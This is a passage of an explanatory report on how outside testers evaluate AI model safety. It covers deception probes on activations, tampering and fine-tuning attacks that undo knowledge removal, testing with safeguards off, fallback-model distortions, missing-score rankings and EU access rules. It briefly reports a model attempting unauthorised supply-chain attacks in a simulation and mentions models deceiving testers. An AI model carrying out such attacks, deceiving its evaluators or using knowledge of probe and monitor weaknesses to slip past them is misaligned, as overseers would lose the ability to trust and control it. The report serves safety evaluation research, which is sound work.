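Here a is the list of activations at one layer. The tester collects labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and finds the w and b that best separate them. A high score on a new answer then suggests deception. A probe works even if the model writes no reasoning, so it could partly make up for less informative traces. But a probe trained on staged lies might be detecting fiction instead of deception, so the tester has to check it on examples from a different setting. A stronger test is to change the activations while the model runs. If suppressing a pattern changes the behaviour, the pattern probably helps cause it.

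Fine-tuning helps testers distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that refuses to use it. The tester trains the model briefly and checks whether a dangerous ability appears. If a few examples are enough, the ability was probably there already, hidden by the model's tendency to refuse. But training can also teach new skills, so a careful tester leaves the dangerous information out of the training examples, or gives the same training to a model known to lack the ability for comparison.

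### Evidence that white-box tests find more

Casper and colleagues give the fullest case for these methods. They argue that a tester who sees only inputs and outputs must guess which inputs matter because there are too many to try them all. Such tests have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). They also can't distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs without fixing the cause.

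White-box access gives testers more kinds of attack than black-box access does, and those attacks are more efficient. Casper and colleagues add that a model that withstands them gives stronger grounds for confidence than one that has withstood only black-box attacks. Their paper reviews other researchers' experiments and doesn't measure how much each level of access adds on the same models.

Che and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, made a more direct comparison. They applied methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models, then tried to recover it with five attacks that changed only the input and six that changed the model's activations or weights (tampering attacks). The success of the tampering attacks predicted the success of input attacks not used to make the prediction, and generally gave the more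 cautious estimate. Fine-tuning could undo even the best removal methods within 16 small updates to the weights. Charnock and colleagues cite this work as evidence that testers attack a model more effectively when they have access to its internals.

If 30 handwritten attacks fail in a black-box test, the tester knows only that those 30 failed, and someone more skilled might still succeed. A tampering test's estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, which is usually the safer error. For most closed models, outsiders have only black-box results.

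### How far the results apply to closed models

Most published white-box results come from open-weight models because researchers can access their weights. Casper and colleagues observe that academic evaluations have historically relied on openly available models, while outside audits of closed models have mainly been black-box. Likewise, in Inspect, the two tools for studying activations, TransformerLens and nnterp, are among the options for models that run on the tester's own machine.

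Testers who lack access to a closed model's weights can partly work around this by developing an attack on an open-weight model and trying it on the closed one. If the attack works, the closed model has the weakness, but if it fails, the testers learn little, because an attack designed with the closed model's own gradients might have worked.

Some providers also sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads examples and gets a modified model without seeing its weights. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, used such services to fine-tune GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and a Gemini model for *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. This let it run a kind of test that normally requires white-box access. But the provider decides which models customers can fine-tune and what data they can use, so the service can't fully replace access to the weights.

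The methods and general lessons of white-box research apply to closed models better than its numerical results do. If several ways of removing knowledge turn out to be shallow on small open-weight models, that is a reason to suspect that similar methods are shallow in other models too. But it doesn't justify assuming that knowledge removal would also fail within 16 steps on a much larger closed model, since the developer may have used different methods and doesn't say which.

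As with prefill attacks, the danger differs between models. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, but for a closed model without a fine-tuning service, a poor test result would matter mainly if someone stole the weights.

### The bare model and the deployed system

A test of a deployed system measures the model together with the provider's safeguards, such as classifiers that check each request and each answer. A test of the bare model leaves those safeguards out. The two invented systems below would get the same score in a test of the deployed system:

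| System | Harmful requests the model would help with | Requests the filter lets through | Harmful requests that get help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| B | 1% | 100% (no filter) | 1% |

The last column is the product of the other two, assuming the filter is equally likely to catch any harmful request. If someone finds a way around the filter, system A's rate rises to 20% and system B's stays at 1%. Only a test of the bare model would reveal this difference in advance.

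There are two ways to remove the safeguards. One is to use a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse requests. It lets a tester measure what the model can do, but not how often the released version would agree to a request. The other is for the provider to turn off its classifiers and leave the model unchanged, so that the tester sees how the released model behaves without them.

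UK AISI took this second approach when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the institute turned off the model's cyber classifiers to see what it would attempt without them. Another model simulated the whole exercise, so no real system was at risk. Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. If the classifiers had been on, they might have blocked some of these attempts and hidden part of that difference.

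### Before and after mitigation

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should report results both with and without safeguards (its term for safeguards is "mitigations"). FAR.AI compared what companies had published for models that are now several generations old:

| Model | Results without safeguards | Results with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, on "low-refusal" versions | No |
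| Google Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Qwen-2.5 | No | Basic |
| DeepSeek R1 | No | No |

Anthropic didn't clearly define "low-refusal", so readers couldn't tell how much of the refusal training remained. Meta had published only a general statement that it hadn't found Llama 3.1 405B meaningfully helpful to malicious users. A chart of these companies' published results would have compared scores that measured different things.

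FAR.AI then tried to measure both sides itself. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it used WMDP-Chem, a set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related chemistry, as a substitute. The questions are mild enough that filters usually let them through. FAR.AI then rewrote them as openly dangerous requests and measured how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on WMDP-Chem | Compliance with dangerous requests |
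|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had similar compliance rates, but o1 scored much higher on knowledge, so a failure of its safeguards would have mattered more. FAR.AI set thresholds of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and only GPT-4o exceeded both. FAR.AI describes the thresholds as arbitrary and the exercise as a proof of concept, not a formal safety evaluation.

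The substitute is much weaker than testing a helpful-only model. Answering multiple-choice questions about chemistry is very different from planning the work. Safety training may also lower a released model's score even on mild questions, so a low score is not good evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

### When another model answers

When Anthropic's classifiers decline a request, refusal fallback passes it to another Claude model. The tester's software still receives an ordinary answer, so it can be unclear which model the test has measured. UK AISI's example in the Inspect documentation sends requests to Claude Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback.

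Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests under that configuration. The classifiers decline 60, which go to Opus 4.8, and it helps with six. Fable 5 receives the other 40 and helps with two. A script that only counts harmful answers would report a rate of 8% for Fable 5, although Opus 4.8 wrote six of the eight.

| What the tester wants to know | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful help from the system with fallback | 8% |
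| Harmful help from the system without fallback | 2% |
| Harmful help from Fable 5 alone, without classifiers | Between 2% and 62% |

The last range is wide because nobody knows how Fable 5 would have handled the 60 requests it never received. Fallback can also distort results in the opposite direction. In a test of biology knowledge, Opus 4.8's mistakes would lower Fable 5's score.

Results also depend on where the model is hosted, because fallback works only on Anthropic's own API. Inspect ignores the setting, with a warning, on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. If the classifiers behaved identically everywhere, the same script would give 8% on Anthropic's API and 2% on Bedrock. Since July 2026, Anthropic has also offered a default mode that picks a recommended fallback model based on the refusal category. A test that covers several kinds of harm could therefore combine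 answers from more than two models under one model's name.

The Inspect framework records each fallback, so testers who check the logs can separate the two models' answers. They can also leave the feature off and count declined requests as blocked. The better choice depends on the test's purpose. A company that uses fallback in its own product has good reason to test the two models together, but should report the result under both models' names.

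Even with fallback off, a scorer that treats every refusal as safe could miss harmful text. Anthropic distinguishes refusals that come before any output from those that come partway through an answer, when the model may already have written something harmful.

### Why filter tests don't apply to downloaded weights

Downloaded weights include the effects of a model's refusal training but not a provider's filter. The tester could add a filter, such as a second open-weight model that screens requests, but the result would depend on the tester's choice of filter. Other users might run the same weights with a different filter or none.

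Outside testers can sometimes measure part of a filter's effect on a closed model. With Google's adjustable filter, a tester can run the same prompts at each of the four thresholds, from blocking even low-probability cases to blocking nothing, and count how many harmful answers the filter stops and how many harmless ones it blocks by mistake. The test covers only the filters that customers can adjust, so other safeguards may still be active even at the lowest setting.

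For open-weight models, the closest equivalent is testing whether built-in refusals survive fine-tuning. This tests a different safeguard, so a results table would need a separate column for it.

### Who gets what

How many of these tests a person can run on a closed model depends largely on who they are. The table shows the usual situation.

| Tester | Access before release | Readable reasoning | Safeguards off | Weights |
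|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | Summaries at most, for OpenAI and Anthropic | Only settings that customers can adjust | No |
| Academic researchers | Rarely | Mostly as for the public | Rarely | No |
| Contracted evaluators | Sometimes, often for days | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Government institutes | Often, but not assured | Sometimes | Sometimes | Unconfirmed |

Academic researchers mostly use the same products as everyone else. Anthropic's programme for access to retired models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, helps them repeat old experiments but doesn't give them the weights.

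Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass a verification programme, such as one for cybersecurity. It says the model has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, which is on general sale. Tests of Fable 5.2 may therefore show much of what Mythos 5.2 can do, but outsiders can't check whether the two models refuse the same requests.

Contracted evaluators can get considerably more access. Charnock and colleagues report that companies have given some of them reasoning traces, helpful-only versions and models with the classifiers off. But access varies from one evaluation to the next, and evaluators often can't verify what the company tells them about the model. Deadlines can also rule out tests that the company permits. The safety lab Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and building a probe or comparing several fine-tuned versions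 could take longer than that.

Government institutes can lose access for political reasons. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, reports that, according to Politico, the White House asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request concerned Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies released on 22 September 2026. A senior US official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the report when Kelly's article appeared. Once a model is public, UK AISI can test it as any customer could, but it still needs the company's help to turn off the classifiers or obtain a helpful-only version.

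## How missing results distort comparisons between models

Testers get different access to different models, so tables that compare many models usually have blank cells. Anyone who ranks models from such a table has to decide how to treat the blanks, and that decision can change the order.

### A ranking with one blank

Suppose two models, A and B, are compared on four safety tests, each scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. Model B cannot take the fourth test because its API lacks a feature the test requires.

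| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 85 | 60 | 50 | 71.25 |
| B | 85 | 80 | 55 | Feature missing | 73.3 |

B has the higher average, although A beat it by five points on every test they both took. The fourth test was A's worst, so it lowers A's average and leaves B's alone. If B had scored x on it, B's average would have been

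(85 + 80 + 55 + x) / 4 = 55 + x/4

B's missing score, x, is between 0 and 100, so B's average over all four tests is between 55 and 80. It would be higher than A's if x were above 65. The table doesn't include x, so it isn't enough to determine which model has the higher average.

Averaging only the available scores still involves a guess, because it gives the same result as filling B's blank cell with B's own average, 73.3. That is 23 points more than A scored on the same test, and few testers would defend it as an estimate. The method also rewards providers for gaps, since a model's average is higher when the provider's API can't support a test on which the model would have scored below that average. There is no evidence that any provider has removed a feature for this reason, but a ranking shouldn't create an incentive to do so.

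### Random and non-random gaps

How much a blank distorts a comparison depends on why it is there. Statisticians distinguish three cases:

| Type of gap | What affects the chance of a blank | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing related to the models or their scores | A power cut destroys part of a night's runs | Results are less precise but not biased |
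| Missing at random | Only things the tester has recorded | To save money, the tester runs half of the large models, picked by lot | The tester can correct for it by comparing models of similar size |
| Missing not at random | The missing score itself, or something unrecorded that also affects it | A company publishes only the results it likes | The remaining scores can't show how large the bias is |

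Gaps caused by missing features are usually of the last type, because the same design choices can affect both the feature and the score. For example, a developer that hasn't trained a model to use tools has little reason to offer native tool calling, so the model can't take AgentHarm as designed. Its harm score would probably have been low, but because of the lack of training in tool use rather than safer behavior.

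Missing prefill results could bias a comparison in either direction. A developer might remove prefill because its models are vulnerable to prefill attacks, in which case the missing scores would have been bad. But the missing scores would have been good if a developer worried about these attacks both removed the feature and trained its models to resist them. Readers can't tell from the table which happened.

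Testers cannot correct for the scores of models that lack a feature just by recording which models lack it and treating the scores as "missing at random". They can correct for model size because some large models still have scores, but no model without the feature has a score on the test as designed, so they have nothing to compare. They would have to assume that models with and without the feature behave alike, which is in doubt.

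Some feature gaps are harmless. For example, the single blank in Koc and colleagues' results came from an agent program's configuration, which has no obvious connection to how safely the model behaves.

Researchers don't always classify missing results carefully. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates all three types of gap to test ways of estimating models' abilities. It lists safety refusals among the causes of completely random gaps, along with slow connections and rate limits, but it also uses questions that trigger a model's safety mechanisms as an example of non-random gaps. The second classification is right for safety tests, because a refusal depends on the content of the question and the caution of the model. The simulated gaps also affect individual questions, so a model still has answers to other questions from the same test,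 whereas a missing feature usually removes the whole test.

### Comparing only the shared tests

The simplest remedy is to drop every test that some model didn't take. In the example, A then leads 78.3 to 73.3. This assumes that the dropped test doesn't matter to the comparison, or that it would have ranked the models the same way.

Excluding models with incomplete results loses little data when few scores are missing. Koc and colleagues did this when comparing agent programs and lost one model out of 19. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested 192 models and excluded 23 from its comparisons across benchmarks because each lacked at least one score.

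In sparser tables, almost nothing may be left. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, most of them tests of ability. They looked for the largest groups of models with complete scores on the same benchmarks:

| Benchmarks in common | Models with scores on all of them |
|---|---|
| 4 | 42 |
| 7 | 11 |
| 10 | 7 |
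| 13 | 6 |

The models with complete results may also be unusual. Wang and colleagues got an estimate of +0.41 for the agent-safety test R-Judge using the 18 models that had scores on all three of the tests they were comparing. When they included all 25 eligible models, the estimate fell to +0.23, below the minimum they had set for pursuing it further. They planned the wider analysis after seeing earlier results, so it isn't a clean experiment, but it shows how much a finding can depend on which models have complete data.

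Comparing models only on the tests they can all run excludes the tests with the most demanding requirements, such as probes of activations and tampering attacks. The remaining tests would mostly score written answers. Such tests are the easiest to run and often the least able to find hidden faults.

### Reporting bounds

A tester can instead report B's score as a range from 55 to 80 and leave the ranking open. This is the safest remedy because it assumes only that no score can fall outside the scale, but it is also the least informative. Each blank widens the range by 100 divided by the number of tests, so a model with blanks on five out of ten tests would have a range 50 points wide, which would overlap with almost any other model's.

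Testers can narrow the range by stating an extra assumption. Suppose experts agree that B couldn't plausibly have scored more than 60 on the fourth test. B's average would then be at most 70, and A would lead. Because the assumption is stated, a reader who disagrees with the figure of 60 can try another and see whether the ranking changes.

These bounds account for missing tests but not for chance variation in the scores. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation and industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If each test in the worked example had 100 questions and the two models' errors were independent, A's five-point lead on the shared tests would have a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so even that lead could be due to chance.

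### Filling in the blank

Imputation means estimating the missing score from the scores that exist. Because B scored five points below A on every shared test, a simple version gives B 45 on the fourth, five points below A's score. B's average becomes 66.25, and A leads. This assumes that the two models differ by the same amount on the missing test as on the others.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a much more elaborate version called BenchPress. They found that two numbers per model account for most of the variation in benchmark scores. One reflects general ability, and the other separates areas such as coding and long documents from areas such as competition mathematics. BenchPress estimates these numbers from a model's known scores and uses them to predict the rest. In outline,

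predicted score = overall level + model's offset + benchmark's offset + correction

where the correction is built from the two numbers and captures how well a particular model suits a particular benchmark. The method makes this calculation on a transformed scale that spreads out scores close to 0 and 100.

To test it, the researchers hid half of each model's known scores at random and predicted them. The median error was 4.6 points. The predictions kept pairs of models in their true order on a benchmark 92.1% of the time, allowing a five-point margin on the true scores. In the worked example, B would overtake A only if an estimate of 45 for B were more than 20 points too low. That would be unlikely if the fourth test resembled the benchmarks in this study.

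A safety test with an unusual feature requirement may not resemble the tests in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data. They hid only scores from tests that the models had taken, so the 4.6-point figure is weak evidence about tests that a model couldn't take. They acknowledge that the gaps in their data follow a pattern, with popular models and benchmarks over-represented, and that this violates an assumption behind the standard guarantees for such methods. They also removed models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than eight, which left out the emptiest parts of the table.

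Safety scores may be harder to predict than ability scores. Of the 133 benchmarks, one labelled "Safety" is among the five with the weakest link to general ability. This is only one benchmark, but the result is unsurprising, because you can't tell from a model's skill at mathematics whether it will obey an instruction hidden in an email.

BenchPress gives each prediction a 90% prediction interval and an estimate of reliability. Printing imputed scores in a different typeface, with their intervals, would at least show readers which scores were not measured. But BenchPress calibrates those intervals on known scores, so when a score is missing because the model lacks a feature the test requires, the true score could fall outside the interval more than 10% of the time.

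### Ranking with missing scores

Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, replace scores with rankings. For each test, they rank the models that have scores and consider every complete ranking consistent with that order. Suppose model A beat model B on a test that model C didn't take. C could have come first, second or third, which gives three possible rankings. A is above C in two of them, so A receives two thirds of a win over C. B is above C in one, so it receives one third. They then add up each model's wins across all tests, a method called the Borda count, to get the final ranking.

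The scoring assumes that a model missing a test would have finished in the middle. C receives one third of a win over A and two thirds of a win over B, for a total of one win out of a possible two. With any number of models, missing a test earns exactly the points for finishing in the middle. In a table of 21 models, a model that would have come last on a test gets ten points instead of zero if it misses the test.

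In the worked example, A receives three and a half wins and B receives half a win. A would still lead if B had scored 100 on the fourth test, because the Borda count ignores the size of each win. The method ranks the two models where bounds could not, but only because it measures how many tests a model wins instead of its average score.

Himmi and colleagues also supply a margin of error for one model's share of wins over another:

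c = √(−ln δ / 2z)

Here z is the number of comparisons and δ sets how strict the verdict is. With δ at 0.1 and three shared tests, c is 0.62, so even if A wins all three, its true share of wins could be as low as 0.38. Winning every test is convincing only when there are at least five.

To test how well their method handles missing scores, the researchers removed scores at random from four collections of language tests and compared the resulting rankings with the originals. With about 5% to 40% of scores missing, the method's rankings were closer to the originals than rankings based on a plain average of the available scores, by more than 10 points on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The two methods picked the same best system in 52% of trials on one collection, GEM, and in only 10% on another, GLUE.

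Later work broadly supports the Borda count. *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods* (2025) found that the Borda count and the Copeland method, which counts how many rivals each candidate beats head to head, held up best when 60% of positions were missing. That study ranked category labels, not AI models. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024) uses the Plackett-Luce model, which estimates a single strength for each AI model from whatever comparisons exist. This assumes that a model's strength on the tests it took carries over to the ones it didn't take.

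Like the BenchPress results, these experiments don't show what happens when every recent model from one company lacks scores on the same three tests. Himmi and colleagues removed scores at random, and *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates the quality of benchmarks, removes whole models at random to imitate partial coverage.

| Remedy | Result in the example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Average of available scores | B leads, 73.3 to 71.25 | B would have scored its own average on test 4 |
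| Shared tests only | A leads, 78.3 to 73.3 | Test 4 doesn't matter, or would agree with the rest |
| Bounds | Unsettled, B between 55 and 80 | Scores stay between 0 and 100 |
| Imputation from A's lead | A leads, 71.25 to 66.25 | The models differ on test 4 as they do elsewhere |
| Borda count | A leads, 3.5 wins to 0.5 | B was equally likely to take any place on test 4 |

When results are missing because a model lacks a feature, bounds are the best starting point because they depend least on assumptions about the missing results. The result on shared tests belongs beside them, with a list of the tests left out. Imputation and rank aggregation suit tables with many small gaps that have no common cause.

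### How much is missing, and why

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known measurement of coverage, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The paper introduced HELM, a project to run the same tests on 30 models from 12 organisations. Before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios, even after the team combined results from many papers. The original publications for two major models, Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model, had no datasets in common. HELM raised the average coverage to 96.0%.

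Liang and colleagues explained the remaining 4%. They couldn't get usable probabilities from five models, so they left out the scenarios that required them, such as HellaSwag, a test of common sense. They suspected that some of the five might be unable to supply such probabilities at all. All five had public weights, whereas today the usual obstacle is a commercial API that withholds probabilities. Two models from AI21 Labs had a fault that prevented one question-answering test, and that company's API returned wrong probabilities under certain settings.

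HELM comes closer than any later study to isolating the effect of missing features. The team tried to run every test, companies donated API credits, and two developers gave access to closed models, so cost and lack of interest explain few of the missing results. But software faults as well as missing features contributed to the 4% of results that are missing, and that figure leaves out models the team couldn't reach, including Google's PaLM and LaMDA and DeepMind's Gopher and RETRO. Counting those four as untested would lower coverage from 96% to about 85%.

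Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models. They checked each report for evaluations in seven areas:

| Area | Reports with no evaluation |
|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50.0% |
| Financial costs | 53.8% |
| Environmental costs | 58.6% |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65.1% |
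| Bias and stereotypes | 67.2% |
| Privacy | 82.8% |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 91.9% |

Overall, about two thirds of the cells were empty. Missing API features can't explain this, because a developer has full access to its own model. In ten interviews, people who build or evaluate models pointed to other causes. One interviewee at a for-profit company said evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Another said companies avoid reporting environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. If they are right, some of these gaps are non-random for reasons unrelated to features.

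Reuel and colleagues also collected 248 later sources, mostly from outside evaluators, whose choice of tests could depend on a model's features. They recorded whether each model had open or closed weights but not what its API offered, so their data can't show how many outside tests were never run because a model lacked a feature. Open weights were clearly associated with more detailed reporting only for financial costs. Outside evaluators concentrated on American models, followed by Chinese ones, which Reuel and colleagues attribute mainly to the models' popularity.

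Newer studies are just as unclear about why results are missing. Before filtering, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table of 188 models and 316 benchmarks had scores in only 7.6% of its cells. Many cells are probably blank because developers report newer models' scores on newer benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses the same symbol for all 23 models with incomplete results, whatever the cause. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) records which of ten kinds of risk each of 40 agent-safety benchmarks covers. This identifies risks that lack tests, but doesn't show which models are missing results.

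No study has isolated the share of missing results that features cause.

### A study that would isolate features

Such a study would be fairly cheap, because finding out whether a test can run takes only a few items, not the whole test. A team could choose 40 models and 20 safety tests, which makes 800 cells, and proceed as follows:

1. List what each test requires, such as prefill, native tool calling or activations, before looking at any model.
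2. Obtain permission from providers where their terms of service restrict testing, and record any refusal.
3. Attempt ten items in every cell within a few weeks, and save the errors and warnings.
4. Repeat each failed cell through a second host, if there is one, to separate the model's limits from those of the route.
5. Give each remaining blank a cause. If a cell lacks a feature and would also be too expensive, count it under features, because money alone wouldn't fill it.

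This would show what share of blanks are due to missing features when testers try every test. To find the share in published tables, the team would compare its results with those tables. A published blank that the team could fill must have had some other cause, such as cost or lack of interest, unless the provider had since added the feature.

A second experiment could measure the distortion. The team would run every test on open-weight models that support them all, then hide the scores for tests that a typical commercial API wouldn't allow. Applying each remedy to the remaining scores would show how often it recovered the ranking based on the full scores. Unlike removing scores at random, this would reproduce the real pattern of gaps. It still wouldn't reveal how closed models would have scored, since their developers may have made different design choices.

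### Labelling the blanks

Readers could interpret blanks much better if evaluators explained them. HELM did so in a few paragraphs, but this is rare. Reuel and colleagues had a rule for reports that disclosed a missing evaluation, but they never found such a report.

Current advice doesn't address this problem. ISED's guide tells evaluators to report the model version, the settings and the limits of their results, but it doesn't cover tests they couldn't run. The checklist in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls for benchmark designers to document the risks they excluded and acknowledge that a pass doesn't guarantee safety against untested risks. These disclosures help readers understand a benchmark as a whole, but they don't help them interpret a missing result for one model.

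A short reason code in each empty cell would do more:

| Code | Detail to record | What might fill the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Feature missing | The feature and the route to the model | A new interface or another host |
| Blocked | The provider's message | An agreement with the provider |
| Terms forbid the test | The clause | Permission |
| Technical fault | The error and the date | A repair |
| Too expensive | The estimated cost | Funding |
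| Not attempted | Nothing further | Someone's time |
| Result withheld | Who holds it | Publication |

An evaluator could misuse the codes, for example by marking an embarrassing result as "feature missing". But anyone with access to the same API can check that claim by sending one request. "Too expensive" and "not attempted" are harder to disprove, and "result withheld" depends on the evaluator's honesty.

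Altered runs need a record too, even though their cells contain scores. In the data behind BenchPress, each entry has fields for reasoning effort, temperature, tool use, prompt style, harness and judging model. For coverage gaps, the record should give both the setting that the tester requested and the one that actually applied, because harnesses and gateways sometimes drop a setting without stopping the run. An entry for an altered run might look like this:

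```
{"model": "B", "route": "gateway", "test": "Test 2",
 "score": 80, "status": "altered",
 "requested": {"temperature": 0},
 "applied": {"temperature": "provider default"}}
```

Records like this are most useful when everyone uses the same format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) proposes a common schema for evaluation results and a community repository to hold them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos have already run BenchPress on a table built from that repository. To help with coverage gaps, a schema must also allow entries with a reason code but no score. Otherwise, readers can't tell a test that nobody could run from one that nobody tried.

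Harnesses could assign some of the codes automatically by comparing a test's declared requirements with a machine-readable list of the model's features. Anthropic's Models API provides part of such a list. Besides the fields for turning reasoning off, it gained fields in October 2026 that show whether a model accepts Anthropic's web search and code execution tools. None of that month's additions covers prefill, temperature or forced tool choice, which several safety tests require.

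Names in providers' feature lists can also mislead. Anthropic's API has two fields called "code_execution" at different levels. One shows whether the model accepts the code execution tool, and the other shows whether code can call the other tools in a request. A harness that read the wrong one could mark a test as impossible when it would have run. Providers would need to agree on names and definitions before one program could read all their lists, and each list would have to describe a model on a particular host, since features vary between hosts. Until then, sending a trial request before each run is more reliable than reading the lists.

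## What current rules and standards say about evaluator access

Providers decide which features their APIs offer unless a law or agreement requires more. The European Union has gone furthest in creating such requirements. Its regulators can demand access to almost any part of a model, and many large developers have committed under a voluntary code to give outside evaluators some of the features that safety tests need. Most other rules and standards cover what evaluators should record or what companies should publish, and leave evaluators to negotiate access.

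### The European Commission's power to demand access

Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models, which include large language models. The office can do this to check whether a company is complying with the Act when the information already gathered is insufficient. It can also do so to investigate EU-wide risks from the most advanced models, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can request access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Each request must include the reasons for it, a deadline and the fines for failing to provide access.

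The Commission has had this power in practice only since August 2026. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but enforcement was due to start a year later, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed arrangements. The institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August 2026 as the date the regulation entered into force.

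Under this regulation, every decision to request access must specify the technical means, components and conditions. The access may include:

- APIs and internal access
- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the "system state" during an interaction
- everything that the provider's own employees can access

The Commission can also set minimum speeds for the service. If the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation requires it, the provider must turn off any logging that could record what the Commission does.

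The regulation doesn't name log probabilities, sampling settings, prefill, tool calling, reasoning traces or fine-tuning. This probably matters little to the Commission, because testers with the weights could directly control nearly all of these. The regulation doesn't define "system state", but the phrase could cover activations or an edited conversation. Providers must also ensure that technical constraints don't materially impede an appropriate evaluation. If a test needed a prefill and the provider's API rejected it, the Commission would have a good argument that the provider had to lift the restriction or offer another way to run the test.

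But Article 92 doesn't require providers to offer any of these features until they receive a request, and the request must suit the purpose of the evaluation. Only the Commission and the independent experts it appoints get access. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it considers their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, which could complicate appointing evaluators who already test models for those companies. The experts also have to protect business secrets, so some of their results may never appear in a public model-test matrix.

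### What the Code of Practice requires before release

Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists its signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers the most advanced models. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on the list. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) assessed eight developers against the chapter's rules on outside evaluators, but only four have signed the chapter. The other four can show compliance with the Act in other ways, and Article 92 applies whether or not a company has signed.

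Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety and Security* (2025) requires companies to try to draw out the full range of what a model can do, and to reduce the risk that the model deceives its testers. Suggested methods include changing how much computation the model uses to answer, giving it tools, and fine-tuning it. Testers must at least match the efforts of the attackers they are worried about and the conditions in which people will use the model. If a company plans to sell a model as an agent with a web browser, testing it only in a chat window wouldn't meet this requirement. Appendix 3.3 adds tests of the safeguards against attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaks.

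Appendix 3.4 lists what the people running these tests should receive:

| Resource | What the Code includes |
|---|---|
| Model access | Activations, gradients, logits or other raw outputs, and reasoning traces, "as appropriate" |
| Versions | The version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists |
| Information | The system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate |
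| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests |
| Support | Adequate computing power, staff and engineering help |

The engineering help is partly for finding software bugs and refusals that would make a model look less capable than it is. A tester whose harness keeps failing to read a model's tool calls would therefore have grounds to ask for it.

Appendix 3.5 extends this access to independent external evaluators. They must have relevant expertise, secure systems and, if they need confidential information, an agreement to protect it. The company may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission. If the work gives them access to unreleased weights, the Code's security rules call for background checks.

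The weak point is the phrase "as appropriate". If an evaluator wants activations to run a probe for deception, and the company replies that reading the model's answers is enough, the Code has no procedure for settling the disagreement. Under the Code, the company should also consider the security risks of deeper access, which gives it another reason to refuse. The list includes logits but does not specify how a tester would obtain them, so it is unclear whether a company must provide log probabilities for text in the prompt, which likelihood scoring requires.

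The AI Office can still review the company's choice. Under Measure 7.3, the company sends the office a report describing the access and other resources it gave to internal and external testers, or arranges for the external evaluators to describe theirs directly. In the same report, the company must compare the risks with safeguards in place against those of the fully elicited model. This is close to the before-and-after comparison that FAR.AI wanted companies to make, except that it goes to a regulator.

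The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues sometimes describe this as a requirement, but a company that allowed less time could argue that its case was unusual. That argument would be hard to make for a period of less than a week, which is what two outside evaluators had for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Access after release

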